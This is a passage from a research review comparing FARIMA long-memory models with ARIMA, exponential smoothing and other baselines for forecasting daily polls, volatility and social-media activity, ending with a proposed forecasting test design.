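Hassler and Pohle conclude that FARIMA methods are clearly superior. The table largely supports this at 12 steps ahead but not at one step, where exponential smoothing was at least as good as FARIMA with d fixed at 0.5 in all four cases. Each figure is based on one forecast from each of 1,000 series, so differences of about 1% could be chance. The 2.9% advantage of exponential smoothing when d = 0.7 is less likely to be chance, and 0.7 is a typical value for polls.

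Fixing d at 0.5 mainly protects against large errors. When the series had an AR term, fixing d gave better forecasts than estimating it at both horizons in the table, even though 0.5 was never the true value. Without an AR term, estimating d was usually slightly better. Hassler and Pohle therefore recommend the fixed value as the default, and warn that any gain from estimating d is likely to be small compared with the risk.

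For series with d near 0.7, ordinary differencing is also a fairly safe choice. Hassler and Pohle describe a 1994 study in which Smith and Yadav used ARIMA models with d = 1 to forecast fractional series with d between 0.7 and 1.3. The forecasts lost little accuracy when the true d was below 1, but could lose more when it was above 1. The study didn't account for the error in estimating d, and doing so would have made ordinary ARIMA look even better.

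### Sample length and horizon have different effects

Hassler and Pohle's results let us separate the two. The next table compares FARIMA, with d estimated, to an ordinary AR model on series with d = 0.4. Negative numbers mean FARIMA did better. In the last row, each shock also spreads over ten days through nine MA terms with declining weights, much as it would in a rolling polling average.

| Short-run terms in the series | 60 obs., 1 step | 60 obs., 12 steps | 300 obs., 1 step | 300 obs., 12 steps | 1,500 obs., 1 step | 1,500 obs., 12 steps |
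|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.6% | −3.7% | −1.4% | −2.8% | −0.7% | −1.6% |
| AR coefficient of 0.5 | −0.3% | +0.5% | −0.6% | −1.6% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Nine MA terms | +0.5% | +7.8% | +0.1% | +9.3% | +0.3% | −0.3% |

The treatment of d generally matters more at longer horizons, whether it helps or hurts the forecast. One step ahead, the AR terms can compensate for a wrong d, so even in the last row the two models are within 0.5% of each other. Twelve steps ahead, most of the short-run effects have faded, and d largely determines the forecast.

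When a series has no short-run terms, FARIMA's advantage is largest in the shortest samples, because it has little to estimate besides d, while the AR model has several coefficients. When short-run terms are strong, FARIMA needs a long sample to distinguish them from long memory. For the series with nine MA terms, the typical error in the local Whittle estimate of d was about 0.8 with 60 observations, 0.6 with 300 and 0.2 with 1,500.

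Crato and Ray's advice to reserve FARIMA for long series therefore makes sense when the forecaster has to separate the effect of d from those of several other terms. It is too strict when the series is simple or the forecaster fixes d in advance.

Using fewer cycles to estimate d also helps. With 300 observations and nine MA terms, reducing the number of cycles from 40 (T^0.65) to 17 (T^0.5) lowered FARIMA's 12-step error to about the same level as the AR model's.

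### Inflation

Hassler and Pohle also forecast US consumer-price inflation from 1948 to 2017, refitting each model to the most recent 180 months. The AR model's RMSE exceeded that of FARIMA with d fixed at 0.5 by 1% one month ahead, 3% six months ahead and 8% two years ahead. In German data, at horizons of three months or more, the AR model beat all three versions of FARIMA with an estimated d, but not the version with d fixed at 0.5.

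The inflation data are year-on-year, so each monthly figure covers 12 months of price changes and shares 11 of them with the next. This overlap creates strong short-run dependence, which makes d hard to estimate. A polling average that reuses the same polls for several days would create a similar problem.

Another test on the US series used a shorter fitting window of 60 months. Six months ahead, the AR model's RMSE was 33% higher than FARIMA's with d = 0.5. But the ARIMA(p,1,0) was 3% better than that FARIMA, so FARIMA's main advantage here was over an undifferenced model with too many coefficients.

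Bhardwaj and Swanson's 2006 study, which Hassler and Pohle summarise, found that FARIMA forecast financial series better than its competitors, but the results for macroeconomic series were less clear. They attributed the difference mainly to the financial series being much longer.

### Stock-market volatility

Realized volatility measures how much prices move within a day, and researchers often calculate it from prices at five-minute intervals. It is the closest well-studied substitute for a daily attention series because it is always positive, rises sharply on news and falls slowly afterward.

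Vera-Valdés (2020) forecast the realized volatility of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Estimates of d ranged from 0.42 to 0.45. The models used rolling windows of 2,049 days, and every forecast was for a day in 2018. The table shows the RMSE, averaged over all steps up to each horizon.

| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days | 22 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARIMA(0,d,1) | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
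| FARIMA(0,d,0) | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.056 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| AR(50) | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| HAR | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| No change | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.046 |

The best FARIMA model clearly beat the other models only at the longest horizons. At horizons of up to five days, it did no better than repeating the last value. The wrong short-run terms could also make the forecast much worse. A FARIMA(1,d,1) had a one-day RMSE of 0.829, about 46 times that of the best models, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed.

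The preprint used earlier data, with forecasts beginning at the end of 2014. ARMA models were in the model confidence set more often than FARIMA models at 5 and 10 days, about as often at 22 days, and far less often at 120 days. Volatility was away from its mean at the first forecast origin and returned quickly, which gave the faster-reverting ARMA models an early advantage. Vera-Valdés also cites a 2009 study by Martens, van Dijk and de Pooter, in which a flexible high-order AR model seemed preferable to a fractional one for forecasting daily volatility up to 20 days ahead.

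Hassler and Pohle found a stronger result for FARIMA on the same index. They used the logarithm of volatility from 2000 to 2018 and varied the length of the fitting window. The shortest windows, 125 and 250 days, are comparable in length to a political campaign. Tests with these windows are the most useful ones on real daily data, since the forecasts cover more than a decade. The table again shows RMSE relative to FARIMA with d fixed at 0.5.

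| Days in window | Days ahead | FARIMA, d estimated | AR | ARIMA(p,1,0) | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1 | −0.1% | +1.5% | +2.7% | 0.0% |
| 125 | 5 | +0.2% | +3.7% | +5.7% | +4.4% |
| 250 | 1 | −0.2% | +0.9% | +2.5% | +0.7% |
| 250 | 5 | +0.2% | +3.4% | +6.4% | +5.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | −0.1% | +0.9% | +0.8% | +1.3% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.0% | +2.6% | +2.4% | +5.0% |

With a 125-day window, exponential smoothing forecast the next day as well as FARIMA but was 4.4% worse on the fifth day. Estimating d made almost no difference at any window length, probably because log volatility needs few short-run terms. FARIMA's gains over the AR and ARIMA models were mostly larger in the two shorter windows, as in the simulations without short-run terms.

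HAR came closer to FARIMA's accuracy. With 500-day windows, its RMSE was 0.2% above that of FARIMA with d = 0.5 at one day ahead, 0.4% above at five days and 0.9% above at ten. A forecaster can fit HAR by ordinary regression, without estimating d or choosing p and q. All these comparisons date from 2020 or earlier, and none includes a pretrained forecasting model, which is trained on a large collection of other series before being applied to the one being forecast.

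Volatility is probably an easier case for FARIMA than daily polls because it is measured with less noise. A US trading day has 78 five-minute intervals, so chance error in that day's measured volatility is roughly 8%, compared with a typical one-day forecast error of about 30%. In a daily poll, sampling error can be larger than the change in opinion, so the forecaster may need an MA term, which makes d hard to estimate from a short series.

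## How has FARIMA done on daily polls and social-media series?

Almost all the direct evidence on daily political series comes from one comparison of models on British opinion polls. *Forecasting daily political opinion polls using the fractionally cointegrated vector auto‐regressive model* (Nielsen and Shibaev, 2018) found that FARIMA forecast much better than an ARMA model, but the ARMA model was a weak benchmark. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on daily social-media series, where forecasters routinely use ordinary ARIMA.

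### The YouGov contest

The contest used the same 1,227 YouGov polls from 2010 to 2015 as the estimates of d discussed earlier. It covered only the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats, because YouGov did not report separate figures for UKIP and the Greens until 2012.

Nielsen and Shibaev fitted each model to 600 consecutive polls and forecast 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 50 polls ahead. They repeated this while moving the 600-poll window forward one poll at a time, which produced 627 forecasts at the shortest horizon and 578 at the longest. In a second version of the test, the window always started with the first poll and grew each time.

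A program used the first 600 polls to choose the number of AR and MA terms. It kept that choice for the whole test but re-estimated the coefficients for every window. For all three parties, it chose FARIMA(0,d,0) as the fractional model and an MA(1), with d = 0, as the ARMA model.

The table shows the results for the moving window. The RMSE combines the errors for the three parties and is in log-odds. Five polls usually cover one week and ten polls two weeks.

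| Model | 1 poll ahead | 5 polls | 10 polls | 50 polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA, here an MA(1) | 0.1250 | 0.1597 | 0.1612 | 0.1715 |
| Cointegrated VAR (d = 1) | 0.0838 | 0.0885 | 0.0979 | 0.1353 |
| FARIMA(0,d,0) | 0.0808 | 0.0884 | 0.0963 | 0.1319 |
| Best fractionally cointegrated VAR | 0.0785 | 0.0813 | 0.0858 | 0.1162 |

FARIMA's RMSE was 35% lower than the ARMA model's for forecasts one poll ahead, 45% lower at five polls and 40% lower at ten. With each party at its average share, FARIMA's typical error for the next poll was about 1.3 percentage points for both the Conservatives and Labour, and 1.0 for the Liberal Democrats.

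The Liberal Democrats, the smallest party, account for about two-thirds of FARIMA's combined squared error one poll ahead, because the log-odds scale magnifies changes in small shares. For readers interested mainly in the two large parties, each party's own error is more informative. Ten polls ahead, the best fractionally cointegrated VAR had an RMSE 19% lower than FARIMA's for Labour but only 5% lower for the Conservatives.

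### What the other parties' polls add

FARIMA forecasts each party's share from its own past values. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series together, so a fall in Labour's share can change the forecast for the Liberal Democrats.

A cointegrated VAR also uses long-run relationships between the series. Two parties' shares may each wander a long way while some weighted combination of them stays near a fixed level. The series are then cointegrated. If the combination moves away from its usual level, the model expects one or both parties to move back towards it. In the ordinary version each series has d = 1, and the model for the parties' log-odds X is

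(1 − B)Xₜ = α(β′Xₜ₋₁ + ρ′) + short-run terms + εₜ

The weights in β define the long-run combinations, and ρ sets their usual levels. The bracket measures how far the combinations were from those levels in the last poll, and α sets how strongly each party responds.

The fractionally cointegrated VAR replaces 1 − B with (1 − B)^d and replaces the gap in the last poll with a weighted sum of past gaps. A second parameter, b, measures how much less persistent the combinations are than the individual party series. In one version fitted to all 1,227 polls, d was 0.62 and b was 0.27, so the combinations still had a d of about 0.35. Setting d and b to 1 gives the ordinary cointegrated VAR.

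Nielsen and Shibaev tried four versions, which differed in whether b had to equal d and in how they treated the level of the series. The improvement over FARIMA ranged from nothing to 2.9% one poll ahead, from 2.9% to 8.1% five polls ahead, and from 4.6% to 10.9% ten polls ahead. At 50 polls ahead, one version was 2% worse than FARIMA and another was 12% better. Different versions did best with the moving and growing windows, so a forecaster choosing a version in advance should expect less improvement than the best figures in the table.

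The comparison between the two kinds of VAR is better evidence about fractional d, because both use the polls of all three parties. The best fractional version's RMSE was 6% lower than the ordinary VAR's when forecasting one poll ahead, 8% lower at five polls and 12% lower at ten. All four fractional versions beat the ordinary one at every horizon and with both kinds of window, in all 56 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, since they all come from the same three parties and largely the same polls.

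The long-run relationships may also be specific to those years, so a forecaster working on another country or period can't assume that similar ones exist. When Nielsen and Shibaev fitted a five-party model to the polls from June 2012 onwards, the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who governed together, tended to move in the same direction over the long run, while Labour and the Greens moved in the opposite direction. The trend common to all five parties closely followed UKIP's share, and Nielsen and Shibaev interpret it as a measure of Euroscepticism. Hualde and Nielsen describe an earlier analysis of monthly polls from 1951 to 2000 that found no cointegration between the Conservatives and Labour.

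### Would a simpler model have done as well?

The ARMA model was a poor choice for these polls. It was an MA(1), which allows for correlation between consecutive polls but not between polls further apart. Beyond the next poll, it therefore forecasts the estimated mean, which is close to the average of the last 600 polls, so its errors hardly grow between 5 and 50 polls ahead. FARIMA's 45% advantage at five polls ahead is largely an advantage over a long-run average that may be more than a year out of date.

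It is also unclear how the program selected an MA(1). It was supposed to add terms until the residuals showed no significant autocorrelation, and an MA(1) fitted to such persistent polls should leave a lot of it. Nielsen and Shibaev say that the MA(1) only narrowly beat an AR(1) on the selection criterion and that the AR(1) gave very similar forecasts, but they don't report those forecasts. An AR(1) with a high coefficient should have stayed much closer to the latest poll than the MA(1) did.

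The contest results don't include a no-change forecast, but we can estimate its accuracy. If each poll were as accurate as a simple random sample of 2,000 people, sampling and rounding would contribute an error of about 0.06 on the scale of the table. A no-change forecast uses the last poll to predict the next, and both contain this error, so its RMSE would be 0.06 × √2, or slightly under 0.09, even if opinion didn't move at all. This is only about 10% above FARIMA's 0.0808 and far below the ARMA model's 0.1250.

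Exponential smoothing would probably have come closer still, because it averages out some of the sampling error in recent polls. In the simulations described earlier, its one-step-ahead forecasts were slightly better than FARIMA's when d was 0.7 and the series was short. The contest did not include exponential smoothing or any other single-party ARIMA model with d = 1.

The only comparison model with d = 1 was the ordinary cointegrated VAR. FARIMA's RMSE was 3.6% lower one poll ahead, 0.1% lower five polls ahead and 1.6% lower ten ahead. These are small gains over a model that had many more coefficients to estimate, and we can't tell from them how a single-party ARIMA would have compared.

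FARIMA may have been at a disadvantage too. Its squared error was only 20% larger five polls ahead than one poll ahead. If the polls had followed a FARIMA(0,d,0) model with d = 0.6, near the low end of the estimates for these parties, it should have been 90% larger. Sampling error would explain the difference. It adds the same amount to the squared error at every horizon, so the total grows by a smaller percentage even if opinion itself is very persistent.

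An AR or MA term could have allowed for that noise, but the FARIMA model in the contest had neither. When Nielsen and Shibaev later ran the program on the full record of polls, it added an AR term for all three parties. The fractionally cointegrated VARs had such terms throughout. In the two versions with b equal to d, the coefficients on each party's own recent movements were between about −0.5 and −0.7, so the model predicted that part of each movement would reverse, as would happen if some of the movement were sampling error. Some of the VARs' advantage over FARIMA may therefore come from handling noise better, and the contest can't separate this from the benefit of using the other parties' polls.

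### What the contest implies for a 100-day series

The training windows were also much longer than most campaigns, since 600 business-day polls cover more than two years. With 100 polls, a FARIMA(0,d,0) model would still have only d and a level to estimate for each party. But the fractionally cointegrated VAR with a separate b and a starting level has 22 coefficients for three parties, excluding those that describe the shocks. Even with the full record, adding a second lag to one of the simpler versions of this VAR produced no sensible estimates, and Nielsen and Shibaev used only the simplest version for five parties because the others were too hard to fit.

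Fitting FARIMA to more than 600 polls seemed to make little difference to its accuracy. With the longer window, its RMSE went from 0.0808 to 0.0818 one poll ahead, from 0.0884 to 0.0867 five polls ahead, and from 0.0963 to 0.0948 ten polls ahead. This is mildly encouraging for shorter series, but going from 600 polls to 100 is a much larger relative change.

The test is also smaller than the count of 600 forecasts implies, because the forecasts for ten polls ahead cover only about 62 separate periods, and those for 50 polls ahead cover about 12. All of these periods fall within one parliament, and the tables don't include standard errors for the differences between models. A gap of 1% or 2% could easily be due to chance, though a gap of 35% is too large to dismiss that way.

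Nobody seems to have repeated the forecast comparison elsewhere. The research database RePEc lists only one later application to political opinion, a study of presidential approval in Peru, among the works that cite *Forecasting daily political opinion polls using the fractionally cointegrated vector auto‐regressive model*.

A researcher could settle much of this with little effort by repeating the comparison on the YouGov polls, using windows of 100 polls and adding a no-change forecast, exponential smoothing, an ARIMA model with d = 1 and a FARIMA model with one MA term. The polling record is long enough for more than 1,100 next-poll forecasts.

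### From the next poll to the election

A model that forecasts the next poll well can still forecast an election poorly. The table shows several models' predictions for the British election of May 2015, based on the polls available the day before. The last column gives the average size of the error for the three parties.

| Forecast | Conservatives | Labour | Liberal Democrats | Average error (points) |
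|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last YouGov poll | 34.0% | 34.0% | 10.0% | 2.8 |
| ARMA | 34.2% | 37.1% | 9.8% | 3.7 |
| FARIMA(0,d,0) | 33.9% | 34.1% | 9.2% | 2.6 |
| Cointegrated VAR | 33.8% | 33.7% | 8.7% | 2.3 |
| Fractionally cointegrated VAR | 33.9% | 33.8% | 8.9% | 2.4 |
| Result | 36.8% | 30.5% | 7.9% | |

FARIMA improved on the last poll mainly in its forecast for the Liberal Democrats. They had stood at 8% a week earlier, and the model treated part of the rise to 10% as temporary. It made almost no difference for the two large parties. The polls had put the Conservatives about three points too low and Labour more than three points too high, and a model that uses only polls cannot detect an error they all share.

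The forecast intervals had the same problem. Nielsen and Shibaev calculated 90% intervals for election day at each of the last 50 polls. In the three-party analysis, the multivariate models had narrower intervals than FARIMA, and these excluded the Conservative and Labour election results at most of those polls. The FARIMA intervals included the results more often. Narrow intervals are an advantage for forecasting the next poll, but here they made the election forecast look more certain than it was.

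### The Spanish election of 2000

Dolado and colleagues made the other well-documented political forecasts with FARIMA. They fitted a FARIMA(0,d,0) model to 87 quarterly polls for each of five Spanish parties. Before the March 2000 general election, they used the models to predict how many seats the three national parties would win. A quarter is much longer than the horizons that matter for daily series, but their study shows how easily a forecast can look impressive when it isn't compared with a competing one.

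The model forecast 25.3% support for the People's Party in the first quarter of 2000. Its forecasts for that party during 1999 had been too low by one point on average, so the team raised the figure to 26.3%. The party had won 156 seats in 1996 with 24.1% support in the survey, so the team scaled the seats in proportion and got 26.3 × 156/24.1, or 170. The team did the same for the other two parties and used the forecasts' standard errors to calculate a range for each.

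| Party | Seats in 1996, as used in the forecast | Forecast range for 2000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Party | 156 | 165–175 | 183 |
| Socialists | 140 | 123–129 | 125 |
| United Left | 21 | 6–10 | 8 |

Two of the three results fell within the forecast ranges, but the most important one did not. The People's Party won an overall majority (at least 176 seats), which it was forecast to miss narrowly.

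The correction for past errors accounts for much of the forecast's accuracy. Without it, the same formula gives the People's Party 164 seats and the Socialists 132, which are 19 and 7 seats from the result. The correction reduces those errors to about 13 and 1. The average errors in 1999 were 1.0 point for the People's Party, −1.0 for the Socialists and close to zero for the others. These averages measure bias, so individual errors may have been larger.

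The paper reports no forecasts from ARIMA, a no-change rule or any other rival. It compares six FARIMA models, but only by how well they fit past data. The election forecasts therefore show that FARIMA gave plausible results, but not that d helped. Anyone who wants to run the missing comparison can download the data for free from Dolado, Gonzalo and Mayoral (2003), *Long-range dependence in Spanish political opinion poll series (replication data)*.

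### Which simple methods work for online activity?

*Experimental Evaluation of Baselines for Forecasting Social Media Timeseries* (Ng, Mubang and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most detailed comparisons of ordinary ARIMA with several alternatives for forecasting online activity. It uses data from a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, on the Venezuelan political crisis of 2019, Chinese investment in Pakistan and Chinese investment in East Africa. For each subject, it covers five topics on Twitter and the same five on YouTube, making six datasets and 30 series.

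Each series counted posts and other activity by the hour. The team used 52 days to train the models and the next week to choose their settings, then forecast every hour of the week after that. They compared three methods:

- ARIMA, with between 24 and 96 AR terms, as many MA terms, and d set at 0, 1 or 2.
- A Hawkes process, in which each post temporarily raises the rate of further posts. The extra activity faded exponentially, so this version had short memory.
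- A shifted baseline, which repeats the previous week hour by hour.

The team scored the forecasts on six measures. The table shows the number of datasets in which each of the three methods had the lowest error, with activity summed across topics.

| Measure | ARIMA | Hawkes process | Previous week repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total activity over the week | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average percentage error by hour | 3 | 1 | 2 |
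| Shape of the series, allowing for shifts in timing | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Skewness | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Volatility | 1 | 1 | 4 |

ARIMA also had the lowest RMSE of the three in 23 of the 30 individual series. But when Ng and colleagues combined all six measures into one score, repeating the previous week came first and ARIMA came last.

Which result matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. DARPA wanted realistic simulations of online activity, which is full of spikes. Nobody can predict the timing of most spikes, so a forecast that minimises squared error should be smoother than the real series, and the volatility measure penalises that smoothness. FARIMA forecasts are smooth for the same reason, so they would probably score badly on volatility and skewness however well they predicted the average level. RMSE and the error in total activity are more useful for someone who wants to know roughly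 how many posts to expect.

Repeating past activity beat ARIMA more often in one-day forecasts than in one-week forecasts. Across all topics and measures, repeating the previous day won 66 of 90 one-day comparisons on Twitter and 68 of 90 on YouTube. For one-week forecasts, repeating the past won slightly more than half of the comparisons on Twitter and 59% on YouTube. Copying the previous day preserves the daily rhythm of activity, which is a large part of an hourly series, without estimating anything. Daily totals have no such rhythm, so the advantage might not carry over to them.

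The choice of d is the most relevant detail for FARIMA. The program could choose d = 0 but never did for any of the 30 series, in either the one-day or the one-week forecasts. In 13 of the 30 one-week models it chose d = 2, which makes a forecast continue the recent trend and can cause large errors after a burst of attention. On Twitter, ARIMA overestimated total activity on the five Pakistan topics by 271%, and three of those topics had d = 2. A fractional d between 0 and 1 would have pulled the forecasts back towards the average, but the program couldn't choose one.

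These choices are weak evidence about the true d because they depend on which model did best in a single week. The ARIMA models were also unusually large, with up to 192 AR and MA coefficients, and took about 12 hours to fit for each topic. A small FARIMA model might have forecast better just because it had fewer coefficients.

Ng and colleagues also forecast daily totals, so each training series would have had only 52 days. They report that ARIMA's daily forecasts of volume did not differ significantly from the hourly ones, but they don't give the daily errors.

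Events outside the platform limited every method's accuracy. The Venezuelan models were trained on the weeks around Juan Guaidó's declaration that he was interim president. The test week included violent clashes over the arrival of foreign aid, so repeating the previous week couldn't predict the reaction. Iamnitchi, Hall and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than four years of work in the same DARPA programme in *Modeling information diffusion in social media*. They concluded that activity on a topic is predictable one or two weeks ahead, but that accurate forecasts need information about events in the physical world. FARIMA can describe how attention fades after such an event, but it can't predict when the next will happen.

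### Forecasting polls from tweets

Posts can also help predict polls. *Voting Intentions on Social Media and Political Opinion Polls* (2021) forecast the daily national polls for the 2016 US presidential election one day ahead. The polls came from 1,106 surveys by 54 pollsters. The researchers trained their models on about 60% of the days, or roughly 200, so this was close to a short series.

The researchers collected about 386 million tweets about the candidates and used automatic classifiers to find those in which people said whom they would vote for or against. They used these 48,881 tweets to calculate a daily index of support for each candidate. They then tested three machine-learning models, first with only the polls of the previous five days and then with the Twitter index added.

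| Model | RMSE, polls only | RMSE, polls and Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Previous value repeated | 1.898 | |
| Gradient boosting | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| AdaBoost | 0.941 | 0.942 |
| LSTM neural network | 0.914 | 0.95 |

Gradient boosting and AdaBoost each combine many simple models, and an LSTM is a neural network designed for sequences. The best forecast in the table used no social-media data. Adding tweets improved only gradient boosting, which still forecast less accurately than AdaBoost and the LSTM did from polls alone.

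The machine-learning models seem to have halved the error of the simplest method, which repeats the previous value, but that method may have been a weaker benchmark than it looks. The researchers differenced the polls before modelling them, so the method may have repeated yesterday's change instead of yesterday's level. Repeating the change works badly for noisy polls, where a fall often follows a rise. If the polls were pure noise around a fixed level, it would give an RMSE 73% higher than repeating the level.

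*Voting Intentions on Social Media and Political Opinion Polls* also fills in days without a survey by interpolating between the polls before and after, which is a problem because it makes the later poll easier to predict. The paper includes no ARIMA, exponential smoothing or FARIMA model, so we can't tell whether a simple model of the polls would have matched the neural network.

### The missing test on social media

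Other studies of social-media forecasting have used similar baselines. *Social-Media Activity Forecasting with Exogenous Information Signals* (2021) compared its models with a forecast that repeated an earlier week, a Hawkes process and ARIMA, and again limited the differencing order d to 0, 1 or 2.

More recent work focuses on neural networks. *DREAMS* (2026), which predicts engagement with misinformation, found that ARIMA's percentage error was 23.5% lower than a historical average's, and that several neural models did even better. Its statistical baselines did not include FARIMA. *SURGE* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the sentiment of posts, tests ten numerical models, from a no-change forecast and a seven-step moving average to neural networks.

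No published study appears to compare FARIMA with ordinary ARIMA on daily counts of posts, shares of mentions or average sentiment. Claims that FARIMA would forecast such series well therefore rest on results from polls, simulations and stock-market volatility. The estimates of d for online series can't replace a forecasting test, partly because they range from about 0 to 1.

A useful test would need many series, because one scandal can decide the result for any single politician. It could use daily mentions of politicians in several countries and on several platforms, and analyse both the log count and each politician's share of all mentions. Training windows of 60, 100 and 250 days would cover most campaigns, and forecast horizons of 1, 3, 7 and 14 days would show whether long memory helps more in longer-range forecasts.

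The competitors should include the simple methods that the YouGov contest left out:

- the last value, and the value from the same weekday a week earlier
- exponential smoothing
- AR models, and ARIMA models with d = 1
- HAR, with averages over the past week and month
- FARIMA with d estimated, and FARIMA with d fixed at 0.5

Every model would need the same weekday adjustment. Otherwise, one could outperform the others because it handled weekends better. Comparing FARIMA with and without one AR or MA term would show whether any gain came from d or from handling daily noise better.

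The number of series matters more than the number of days. Suppose FARIMA reduces RMSE by 2% on average, but the difference varies between series with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A researcher would need about 125 independent series to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With 30 series, as in the study by Ng and colleagues, the average gain would have to be about 4% for the same chance of detection. Politicians involved in the same scandal or election don't provide independent evidence, so the researcher should group them when calculating the uncertainty and cover as many separate campaigns as possible.
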